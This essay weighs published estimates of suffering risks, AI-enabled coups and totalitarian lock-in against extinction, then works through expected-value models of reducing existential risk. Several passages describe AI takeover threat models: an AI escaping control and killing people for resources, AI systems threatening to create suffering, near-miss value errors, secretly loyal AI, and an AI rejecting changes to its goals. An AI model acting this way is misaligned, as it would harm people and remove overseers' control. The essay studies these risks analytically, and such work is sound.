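More recent work looks at how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, put the chance of this happening in the United States at about 10% in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46* (2025). He called the figure "very made up" and gave a similar probability for AI systems themselves taking over. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a summary of another interview with him, gives 10% for AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years.

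Davidson thinks some conditions for a coup are fairly likely. He expects very few companies to develop superintelligent AI, and sees few effective checks on the people who run them. He is less sure that an executive would do something as drastic as secretly training AI systems to be loyal to them, or that the plan would work once other people had built the military's weapons and checked them for flaws. He suggested a probability of about 40% for each of two uncertain steps, which gives 16% when multiplied, and treated this as roughly 10%. He added that the figure should perhaps be higher, because a head of government could also seize power. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the total would be 19%.

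Davidson's 10% chance of a successful coup in one country is hard to square with Clare's calculation, whose first two steps give only a 6% chance that AI makes permanent rule possible and that anyone in the world tries to use it for that. The two estimates are compatible if many AI-enabled coups produce rulers who can't make their rule permanent or don't try to. But AI systems capable of overpowering the American state would probably also help a ruler stay in power, so someone who accepts Davidson's 10% has good reason to raise Clare's first two probabilities.

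A coup would lead to a lasting terrible future only if the new ruler kept power indefinitely, controlled enough of the world to affect most people, and treated them so badly that extinction would have been better. Davidson notes that a dictator in a weaker country might have little influence on the long-term future, however awful the coup was for the people there. Suppose, for illustration, that one American coup in five led to permanent control of most of the world, and that one in five of those regimes were worse than extinction. A 10% risk of an American coup would then imply a 0.4% risk of a lasting terrible future. Nobody has evidence that would settle either fraction.

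In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, a colleague of Davidson's, considers the wider danger that a handful of people end up making all the important decisions about the future. She gives no number but calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning". 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, well above stable totalitarianism. In an interview with Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar stressed that power could also become concentrated gradually, without a coup, a risk that Davidson's 10% does not include.

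Her category also includes some futures in which most people live comfortably. AI could create so much wealth that rulers could make everyone rich at little cost to themselves. Much repression exists to protect the regime, so rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to jail or torture opponents, though some might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Hadshar doesn't find these points very reassuring, because people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits. Still, because such futures are possible, a probability of extreme power concentration can't be used as a probability of mass suffering.

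### Verbal estimates of suffering risks

Organisations that study s-risks mostly describe the likelihood of these risks in words rather than numbers. 80,000 Hours says it doesn't know how likely s-risks are, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which exists to reduce s-risks, similarly writes in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. The organisation has good reason to emphasise the danger it works on, so this concession deserves some weight. It still considers the worst cases probable enough to matter, and how likely it thinks they are depends on the cause. It thinks any given powerful agent is unlikely to want suffering for its own sake, but finds it more plausible that an advanced civilisation would run detailed simulations for research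 and that some of the simulated beings would suffer as a side effect.

"Much less likely than extinction" gives little idea of the actual probability. If it means a tenth as likely, someone who accepts the superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100 would put the worst outcomes at 0.1%, while someone who puts extinction at 20% would put them at 2%. Two figures from 80,000 Hours allow a rough comparison. Aird's database records its 2017 estimate that the risk of extinction in the next century is probably at least 3%. Clare's 0.3% for stable totalitarianism, which he considers as bad as extinction or possibly worse, is about a tenth of that. But the figures are seven years apart, and Clare's covers only one kind of terrible future.

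Some published figures measure the expected loss in the future's value, which can't by itself distinguish a risk of extinction from a smaller risk of mass suffering. Paul Christiano's guess is that a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by 10%. That could mean a 10% chance of losing everything worthwhile, or a 5% chance of a future as bad as a successful one would be good, because going from +1 to −1 is twice as large a loss as going from +1 to zero.

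### How definitions change the answer

Here are the main judgements, ordered roughly from the broadest definition of a bad future to the narrowest.

| Outcome | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| More suffering than the Earth has seen so far | 80,000 Hours | A real possibility, no number |
| A regime controls part of the future and causes astronomical suffering indefinitely | Althaus | Perhaps more than 1%, no deadline |
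| A world totalitarian government lasts at least a thousand years | Caplan | 5% within a thousand years, or about 0.5% a century |
| A totalitarian regime entrenches its rule indefinitely | Clare | 0.3% over about a century, originally 0.003% with no deadline |
| An outcome worse than extinction | 80,000 Hours | Much less likely than extinction |
| The worst s-risks | Center on Long-Term Risk | Much less likely than extinction |

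In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Althaus and Lukas Gloor give the extreme example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. Under the broadest definition, this event would be an s-risk because the unhappy beings would outnumber everyone alive today by more than a quadrillion to one. But only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, and Althaus and Gloor don't count the event as an existential risk.

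If the definition of an s-risk includes natural suffering, one may already have occurred. Billions of planets in the Milky Way might be able to support life, and some may have animals that suffer from hunger, disease and predators as wild animals do on Earth. If such animals exist and their suffering counts, the probability that an s-risk will occur this century has no clear meaning.

Estimates that consider only human victims can also be too low for the broader definitions. A totalitarian state might mistreat conscious AI systems as well as people. 80,000 Hours suggests that simulated beings could be easier to control, because a regime about to lose power could reset the simulation to an earlier point. Such a state could have few human rulers and subjects but an enormous number of digital victims. This is possible only if digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

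At the narrow end, the answer also depends on how heavily we weigh suffering. Suppose Althaus's coalition of autocracies keeps a fifth of the future and makes life there miserable, while everyone else lives well. If a miserable life is as bad as a good life is good, this future is still much better than extinction, because it has four good lives for every bad one. It is worse than extinction only if a miserable life is more than four times as bad as a good life is good. Someone who thinks extreme suffering is that bad would count Althaus's "more than 1%" as a risk of something worse than extinction, while someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would count almost none of it.

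## Why lasting terrible futures are thought less likely than extinction

The belief that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction rests on argument, because there are no past human extinctions or everlasting dictatorships to count. Most of the arguments concern what powerful people or machines would want. They give good reasons to doubt that anyone will deliberately create misery on a vast scale, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could happen unintentionally.

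The Center on Long-Term Risk sorts suffering risks by cause, following the researcher Tobias Baumann.

| Type | What causes the suffering | Example so far | Possible future example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate ("agential") | Someone wants it, or uses it to get something else | Cruelty by dictators | A ruler punishes enemies indefinitely |
| Incidental | It is a side effect of some other aim | Slavery, factory farming | A civilisation forces digital minds to do its computing |
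| Natural | Nobody causes it | Hunger and disease among wild animals | The same on other planets, where nobody helps |

### More has to go wrong

A lasting terrible future seems less likely than extinction because it must meet more conditions, and each extra condition lowers the probability. It requires a great many victims who suffer severely and have no way out, whereas extinction requires only that everyone die.

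Stephen Clare's article for 80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to totalitarianism. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself permanently. Clare writes that no state has come close to this, but his figures suggest that domination is less of an obstacle than permanence. The Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people at their height and the British Empire about a quarter, but neither empire lasted. Communist regimes governed about a third in the mid-1980s, but they never acted as a single state, and the bloc did not last either.

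Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions as if they were independent can produce an estimate that is far too low, as in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AI could make it possible to settle space, run enormous numbers of digital minds and fix a society's values permanently, so one development could bring about several of the conditions at once.

The argument also compares two different outcomes, each with its own conditions. Adding conditions to a lasting terrible future makes it less likely than it would be without them, but not necessarily less likely than extinction. Extinction by disease, for example, requires an infection to reach and kill almost everyone on Earth, including people on remote islands.

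Extinction and lasting terrible futures are closest in likelihood for AI, because many routes to extinction and to mass suffering begin with the same event, an AI system escaping human control. Max Daniel made this point in a 2017 talk for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk). He argued that s-risks require no technology beyond what people who fear extinction by AI already expect, and concluded that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction by AI. He thought that people dismiss s-risks partly because they judge probabilities by how easily they can recall an example. But nobody can recall a human extinction either, so this habit doesn't explain why people find s-risks less likely than extinction.

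Daniel's conclusion leaves out some conditions. An AI could kill everyone whether or not digital minds can suffer, but most of his scenarios require first that they can suffer, and second that the AI creates vast numbers of them and treats them badly. Someone who gives the first condition a 50% chance and the second a 20% chance should think this kind of s-risk is a tenth as likely as an AI takeover. People could also mistreat digital minds while still fully controlling AI, which would add to the total s-risk.

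Daniel's estimate seems to conflict with the Center's later statement that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. The two differ partly because Daniel counted any outcome with vastly more severe suffering than the Earth has seen so far, while the later statement covers only the worst of these. Still, every kind of s-risk requires extra conditions, which is a reason to lower its probability. How much to lower it depends mainly on how likely those conditions are to occur together.

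### Few people or machines want misery

80,000 Hours suggests that s-risks may be unlikely because agents (people or anything else that pursues goals) generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. If technology gives agents more power to get what they want, the future should contain more happiness and less suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, developed this argument by comparing future agents' preferences with those we would have after long and careful reflection. The two could agree, be unrelated, or be opposed, with future agents valuing exactly what we consider bad. Future agents will probably know more and have more time to think, so if they care about moral reflection, their preferences are more likely to agree with ours than to oppose them. If their preferences drift instead, they will probably become unrelated to ours,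 because there are vastly more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future agents to spend far more resources creating extremely happy minds than extremely miserable ones.

This argument is persuasive about the average agent, but a few exceptions could do a great deal of harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that a mind built to suffer would produce much more suffering from the same resources than one that suffers as a side effect of its work. People with sadistic, hateful or vengeful preferences already exist. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk infers that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually likely to seek power and unusually good at getting it.

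Many more people want retribution than enjoy cruelty for its own sake. They believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even beyond what is needed to reform them or deter others. This belief appears throughout history, so the Center doubts it will fade on its own.

The danger is greatest with fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. A comment on the essay contrasts fanatics with conquerors who only want power. A conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and may be willing to compromise. Fanatics are also a problem for Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument, because people who are certain they are right don't want to reflect on their values.

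Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thinks they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. This weakens the hope that a ruler with nothing to fear would stop mistreating people. But a ruler with AI systems to serve him might not care whether his subjects were willing servants.

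Daniel thinks deliberate cruelty is very unlikely and accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. In his view, the main weakness of the argument from motives is that people can cause terrible suffering without wanting it. Slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour, and people who buy factory-farmed meat want cheap food. In 2020 people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat, up from roughly 10 billion in 1970. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where conditions probably make their lives not worth living.

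Something similar could happen with digital minds. A civilisation might create enormous numbers of them as workers. It might also simulate the evolution of life in detail to predict what other civilisations are like. The simulation could include generations of animals that go hungry and fear predators, and relieving their suffering might make the results less accurate. In both cases, the people in charge could be kind to one another and have no wish to hurt anyone.

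The likelihood of a lasting terrible future depends largely on how much it would cost to avoid the suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but the designer of a digital worker may be able to choose how it feels. If a contented worker costs no more than a miserable one, even slight concern for its welfare would prevent most of the harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that an s-risk of this kind is unlikely if the problem is that easy to solve, but doesn't know whether it is. Daniel adds that the first digital minds able to suffer may be unable to use language, so their makers might never notice that they were suffering.

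The argument from motives therefore supports a low probability for deliberate suffering, especially suffering that somebody wants for its own sake. It applies much less to incidental suffering, and not at all to suffering in nature that nobody causes.

### An indifferent AI has no reason to keep people alive

Most possible goals have nothing to do with human welfare, so an AI system that escapes human control probably won't hate people. It might still kill everyone to take the resources they depend on or to stop them from interfering, but it would gain nothing by keeping billions of people alive in misery. If AI takes over, human extinction therefore seems much more likely than endless human suffering.

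The argument from indifference is a good one about human victims, but an AI might have uses for other minds. Daniel discusses a standard example, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might simulate conscious beings to learn about paperclip production, or to judge how likely it is to meet aliens who would disrupt it. It might also create worker programs that learn through something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. These possibilities all require that digital minds can suffer, which Daniel says most current theories of the mind allow in principle. For anyone confident that only living creatures can suffer, the argument from indifference is very strong.

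The Center describes two other ways AI could cause suffering, both deliberate. In the first, powerful systems with different goals come into conflict. One might threaten to create suffering that another wants to prevent, then carry out the threat if the other refuses to give way. Neither needs to value the suffering itself. Daniel illustrates this with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man wants a digital copy of a human mind to run its owner's house. When the copy refuses, he speeds up its experience of time, only to make it obey and not out of sadism, so that it endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

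Both sides would be better off avoiding such a conflict, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect advanced civilisations to become good at cooperation. They also argue that a civilisation would have to be well coordinated to survive long enough to settle space. But nations also have an interest in avoiding war, and they still fight. The Center thinks that the known causes of war between rational opponents could apply to AI systems too. The argument about survival may not apply to an AI that had seized power from humanity, because it would not have gained that power by cooperating.

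The second possibility is a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. An AI taught nothing about suffering will probably ignore it, but if developers teach it to recognise and reduce suffering, a small mistake could make it increase suffering instead. OpenAI once had a harmless accident of this kind. Its researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could.

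Because near misses are possible, the risks of extinction and mass suffering need not rise and fall together. Better methods for controlling AI should make extinction less likely, but they could make deliberately inflicted suffering more likely if they turn some complete failures into near misses. They could also give a cruel ruler a more reliable tool. Someone who lowers their estimate of the risk of extinction by AI therefore can't simply lower their estimate of the risk of mass suffering by the same proportion.

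### Oppression has to be maintained

Extinction is permanent without anyone maintaining it, but an oppressive regime has to survive year after year, which seems difficult judging by history.

| Regime | Years in power | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge in Cambodia | 4 | Military defeat |
| Nazi Germany | 12 | Military defeat |
| Soviet Union | 74 | Collapse a few years after a reformer took over |
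| North Korea under the Kims | 78 so far | Still in power |

The Soviets held power for 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, not the 79 years that 80,000 Hours gives. The worst oppression ended sooner, since the regime killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953.

Together, these four regimes ruled for 168 years, and three of them fell, a failure rate of about 1.8% a year. At that rate, a regime would have less than a one in 50 million chance of lasting a thousand years. But this calculation assumes that future regimes will be as fragile as past ones. Even a 1% chance that new technology will cut the failure rate to 0.01% a year would give a regime about a 0.9% chance of lasting a thousand years, hundreds of thousands of times higher than the historical rate implies.

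In a 2005 post for Econlib, Caplan asked whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were "inherent or accidental", that is, whether the regimes fell for reasons that will always apply. If their short lives were inherent, he thought, totalitarianism probably didn't belong on a list of global catastrophic risks. He thought they could be accidental, because much of the regimes' trouble came from having freer neighbors.

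Two of his readers disagreed about whether a world state's lack of neighbours would favour dictatorship. One pointed to ancient Egypt, where a form of autocracy lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. The other argued that aspiring dictators need a foreign enemy to justify taking extraordinary powers, and a world state would have no foreign enemies. This second argument is mainly about how a dictator gains power, so it does little to show that an established world dictatorship would fall.

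80,000 Hours lists three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: foreign rivals, resistance at home, and the death or departure of a leader. The political scientist Svolik (2012) divides the domestic threat into one from the public and one from the elites who govern with the dictator. AI could weaken each of these forces.

- **Rivals.** A state with much better AI might overpower other countries, or force them to give in by threatening them. It could then monitor everyone else's technology and destroy any threat before it grew.
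- **The public.** Surveillance and reliable lie detection could expose a resistance movement before it had organised.
- **The elite.** Soldiers have sometimes refused orders to attack their own people, and generals can turn against a leader. A dictator with autonomous weapons and AI administrators would depend much less on either.
- **Succession.** Dictators have tried to put off death, without success. Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions on life extension research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. An AI could carry on a dictator's policies after his death.

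Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how long such an arrangement could last in *AGI and Lock-In*, which 80,000 Hours calls the most extensive discussion it has seen. They argue that institutions run by AI could pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change because people die and their successors reinterpret the instructions they inherit. A computer can store a detailed description of an institution's values and repair any damage to it with error correction. AI systems can apply those values to new situations, and people can check later versions against the original for drift. Copies kept in many places would protect the institution from local disasters.

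This analysis shows that permanence may be technically possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely anyone is to achieve it. The institution needs AI that reliably does what its founders intended, and enough power to defeat any challenger. Technology might also help its opponents, for example by making it easier for dissidents to share information.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that any power could last for ever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Even if he is right, a billion years of misery would still be a lasting terrible future by any ordinary standard.

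In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Will MacAskill argues that several fairly likely developments this century could, like extinction, have effects that last almost indefinitely. They include institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. In a summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that he is not very confident these events will occur.

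Lock-in could also preserve a good or mediocre society. If a fairly decent government entrenched itself first, it could keep terrible regimes from ever gaining power. The technology makes whatever comes first more likely to last, so its effect on the probability of a terrible future depends on who gets to use it.

Permanent human oppression would have to be maintained, which is a good reason to think it less likely than extinction, though AI could make this reason much weaker. The reason hardly applies to incidental suffering, because powerless victims don't have to be held down. Factory farming, for example, has grown for decades without any resistance from the animals. If an AI had taken control and was causing suffering as a side effect, its goals might also be very stable, because it would judge any proposed change to them by the goals it already had and would usually reject it.

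### People would resist

Most people and governments would try hard to prevent a permanent tyranny because it would be plainly terrible. 80,000 Hours points out that NATO countries spent almost $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and that some of this spending helps keep any totalitarian state from dominating the world.

But people have at least as much reason to resist extinction, since almost nobody would gain from it, while a tyranny benefits the tyrant and his supporters. Resistance should therefore lower both probabilities, and it can explain why tyranny should be less likely than extinction only if tyranny is easier to stop. It may well be in some cases, because an engineered disease or a hostile AI might kill people before they could organise, whereas a regime usually takes years to extend its power.

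Other governments may not resist as much as the argument assumes. About half of the world's countries are autocracies, according to V-Dem, a research institute that 80,000 Hours cites. David Althaus pointed out in reply to Clare that autocracies have often helped one another. 80,000 Hours says that almost none of the institutions that defend democracy are thinking about how new technology could make conquest permanent.

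Resistance is least likely when the victims are beings that few people care about. Someone who would fight to free human prisoners may never think about a simulated insect or a program that sorts data. People have gradually extended moral concern to other nations and races and, to some extent, to animals, which is a reason for some hope. But meat consumption per person rose for more than 50 years while concern for animals was growing, so greater concern has not been enough so far. Meat grown without animals could end factory farming even if people came to care no more about animals.

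Suffering in nature raises the same problem. People rarely help wild animals, partly because they don't feel responsible for harm they didn't cause, and partly because they fear making things worse. Better forecasting could remove that fear, but people might still not feel responsible, and some would object to interfering with nature at all. If such people settled other planets, they might take wildlife with them, and with it the hunger and disease that wild animals experience on Earth.

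### A good future may need more things to go right

There is also an argument for thinking terrible futures more likely. In a footnote to its profile of s-risks, 80,000 Hours mentions the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, who thinks that a good future may be more complicated than a bad one. Many people believe that a flourishing future needs justice, beauty or freedom as well as happiness, and would lose much of its worth if any of these were missing. A terrible future needs only severe suffering in large amounts. There may therefore be many more ways for the future to go badly than to go well.

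The number of ways something can happen doesn't determine its probability, since people try to bring about some futures and avoid others. Also, most futures that fall short of flourishing would not be terrible. For example, a civilisation of contented people with no art or freedom would lack much that matters, but it would not be full of suffering. DiGiovanni's point is a better reason to doubt that survival will lead to a wonderful future than to expect a lasting terrible one.

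In some mixed futures, some beings suffer while others live pleasant but limited lives. Someone who thinks simple contentment is worth very little will see less to offset the suffering, and so will judge more of these futures to be worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk also finds hope in the same premise, because if mass suffering has relatively simple causes, preventing it may be easier than building a utopia.

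Incidental suffering could be fairly likely even if outcomes worse than extinction are not, because the same future might also contain a great deal of happiness. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that our descendants will create vast numbers of digital minds, a 50% chance that such minds can suffer, and a 30% chance that their makers will neglect the problem. The chance of suffering on an unprecedented scale by this route is then 3%. That is higher than many estimates of the chance of extinction this century, although the 3% is not limited to this century. But the same civilisation might also contain an enormous number of happy beings. If the suffering outweighed everything good in only one in ten of these futures, the chance of an outcome worse than extinction would be 0.3%.

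## From a probability to the value of reducing it

Whether a 3% or a 0.3% chance of catastrophe deserves much effort depends on how much would be lost and on how far anyone can lower the chance. The usual formula multiplies the two:

value of an action = reduction in probability × (value of the future without the catastrophe − value of the future with it)

Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, so the project saves 8,000 lives on average. If we also count people who might be born later, that number grows by many powers of ten.

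Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would save a hundred million lives on average. If people also settle space or live as software, he thinks the future could hold at least 10^52 lives. Even if that number has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. *help me understand this expected value calculation* reports a failed attempt to reproduce this result. Bostrom's inputs give 10^30 lives, ten billion times his stated answer, but the discrepancy doesn't change his conclusion.

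*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that in today's most important decisions, the best options are those that are best for the far future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Greaves and MacAskill start from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. With ten billion lives a century, that alone makes the expected number of future people 10^14, and space settlement or digital minds would raise it to at least 10^24. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early work on detecting asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $5,000 in 2021.

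### When the danger returns every century

These calculations treat the long future as something humanity secures or loses once. But if humanity survives this century, it still has to survive the next. Toby Ord devised a simple model that allows for this, Thomas Adamczewski worked it out in more detail, and the philosopher David Thorstad extended it in *High risk, low reward*.

In the model, each century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity enjoys a century's value only if it survives that long, so the expected value of the whole future is

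v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Those who survive have this century's value, v, plus an expected v(1 − r)/r from later centuries, which add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

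fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so a 10% cut is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. With Ord's 1 in 6, the cut raises the chance of survival by 1 in 60 and protects a future worth 6v, so it is worth 0.1v. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the cut would raise the chance of survival by only 1 in 10,000, but it would protect a future worth 1,000v, so it would also be worth 0.1v.

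A tenth of a century's value is large but not astronomical, equivalent to about a billion lives if a century holds ten billion. Most projects cut the risk by far less than 10%. Thorstad points out that cutting it by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, which may be less than lifting several people out of poverty is worth.

Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. High estimates of risk then weaken the argument even more, because removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

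The assumption of constant value is more doubtful, because later centuries may have more people or better lives. If the next century is worth 2v, the one after it 3v and so on, the survivors' future is worth v/r² instead of v/r, and the action is worth fv/r. With Ord's figure, the 10% cut is then worth 0.6v. Thorstad also calculated the results for faster growth.

| How the value of a century grows | 10% cut when r is 20% | 10% cut when r is 2% | 10% cut when r is 0.2% |
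|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Value could grow with the cube of time if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed and filled each region as they reached it. Preventing extinction would then be enormously valuable if the risk were 2% a century, but at 20%, humanity would probably die out before expanding far.

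Assuming that an action's benefits last doesn't add much to its value either. If an institution founded today cut the risk by a fraction f in every century for as long as humanity existed, it would be worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, or about 0.67v for a 10% cut with Ord's figure for r.

### If the danger passes

If the risk is one in six this century but falls to 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards, the survivors' future is worth 10,000v. A 10% cut in this century's risk still raises the chance of reaching that future by one in 60, so the cut is worth about 167v instead of 0.1v.

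This is the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the dangerous period. The argument depends far more on this hypothesis than on the one in six estimate. If the risk this century were 1% and the later risk were still 1 in 10,000, the same 10% cut would be worth 10v. Raising the present risk from 1% to one in six makes the action about 17 times as valuable, while lowering the later risk from one in six to 1 in 10,000 makes it almost 1,700 times as valuable.

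The danger also has to pass fairly soon. This table uses Thorstad's formula for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with a one-in-six risk in every dangerous century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.7v | 17v | 167v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8v | 80v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 3v | 32v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.6v | 5v |
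| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but has a long life ahead if they survive, should spend heavily to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

The crucial question is why we should expect the risk to fall. People who think it is high today usually blame new technology, which will keep advancing, so the risk seems likely to rise. Sagan and Ord answer that humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise, and that its wisdom could catch up. Ord compares humanity to a young person, and suggests it may grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk by enough. A united world would have more reason to prevent extinction than separate countries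 do, since it would act for everyone. But it would count perhaps 20 times as many people as a large country does, and the worked example needs the risk to fall by a factor of almost 1,700. This objection to the size of the effect is fair, although a modest increase in effort could reduce the risk a lot if some dangers turn out to be easy to remove.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move workers and research from producing goods to improving safety. In his model, risk can rise for some centuries and then fall towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting for billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but finds three weaknesses in it. First, consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas most of the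 danger from AI and engineered disease comes from the technology itself. Second, safety research can create new dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also be used to direct one at the Earth. Third, the model assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, when each country would rather let others pay.

Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of the total risk. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth would probably take over a colony on Mars too. A colony might offer more protection from disease, because its inhabitants would live behind airlocks and could refuse visitors. Over many thousands of years, as people settled other star systems, distance would protect them, since a disaster in one system might take years to reach the next.

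Thorstad sets aside, for lack of space, the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period. The omission is serious because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. If people build AI systems more capable than themselves and keep control of them, much of the danger from AI may be over, and the same systems could detect new diseases early and enforce bans on weapons. But somebody else could build a dangerous system later, and a world stable enough to remove nearly all risk might also never be able to correct its mistakes. Even so, the argument from AI is a better reason to expect a large fall in risk than any of the three that Thorstad examines.

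### What uncertainty about later risk does

The time of perils hypothesis can dominate the calculation even for someone who thinks it is probably false. Someone who gives it a 10% credence, and otherwise expects a one-in-six risk every century for ever, should value the 10% cut at about 17v. At a credence of 1%, the cut is still worth about 1.8v. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar point about discount rates, that when the right rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible one matters most in the long run. A comment under *Extinction risk and longtermism* praises the philosopher Christian Tarsney for treating long-run risk as uncertain in this way. A constant one-in-six risk is also hard to believe over very long periods, since a civilisation that had lasted 80 centuries would probably have faced a much lower risk.

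This reply can go wrong if it combines the danger of one possible world with the long future of another. Suppose that the risk is equally likely to be one in three in every century or 1 in 10,000 in every century. The risk this century then averages about one in six, and there is a 50% chance of a very long future. Multiplying a 10% cut in the average risk by the average future gives a value of about 83v. But risk is constant in both worlds, so the cut is worth 0.1v in each, and 0.1v overall. Nearly all of the expected future is in the safer world, where there is little risk to cut. The astronomical answer holds only if there is a reasonable chance that the risk is high now and low later in the same world.

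The large numbers at the start of this section depend on the same assumption. If the risk is constant, humanity has even a 10^−8 chance of lasting another billion years only if that risk is below about 1 in 540,000 per century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, therefore argues that Bostrom's "small" reduction is enormous, because it refers to the total risk over a billion years. Thorstad is right if the danger persists. If nearly all of the danger lies in this century, a small cut in this century's risk is also a small cut in the total, and Bostrom's calculation holds. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years likewise amounts to a credence that the risk will fall almost to zero.

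### One danger among several

A project that prevents one kind of catastrophe leaves people exposed to all the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who extrapolated from past wars to a low risk of extinction from biological weapons, also estimated the value of spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed this spending would cut the risk by 1% and that 10^16 years of human life were at stake. Thorstad recalculated the cost of each year of life saved, assuming a total existential risk of 20% a century and a benefit that lasts only one century.

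| Basis for the biological risk | Risk per century | Original cost per year of life | Cost after Thorstad's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Second method | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Third method | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so on these assumptions none of the three versions beats them. The first would still be good value for a government, since many are willing to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. The revised costs assume that a 20% risk lasts forever. If the risk were this high only during a short time of perils, the costs would be much lower.

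### How many people would live

The number of future lives is uncertain even if humanity survives. Will MacAskill's figure of 5 × 10^16 assumes ten billion people at a time for 500 million years. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by about 2100 and then decline, because women are having fewer children almost everywhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whom Thorstad cites, calculated that if the average settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born.

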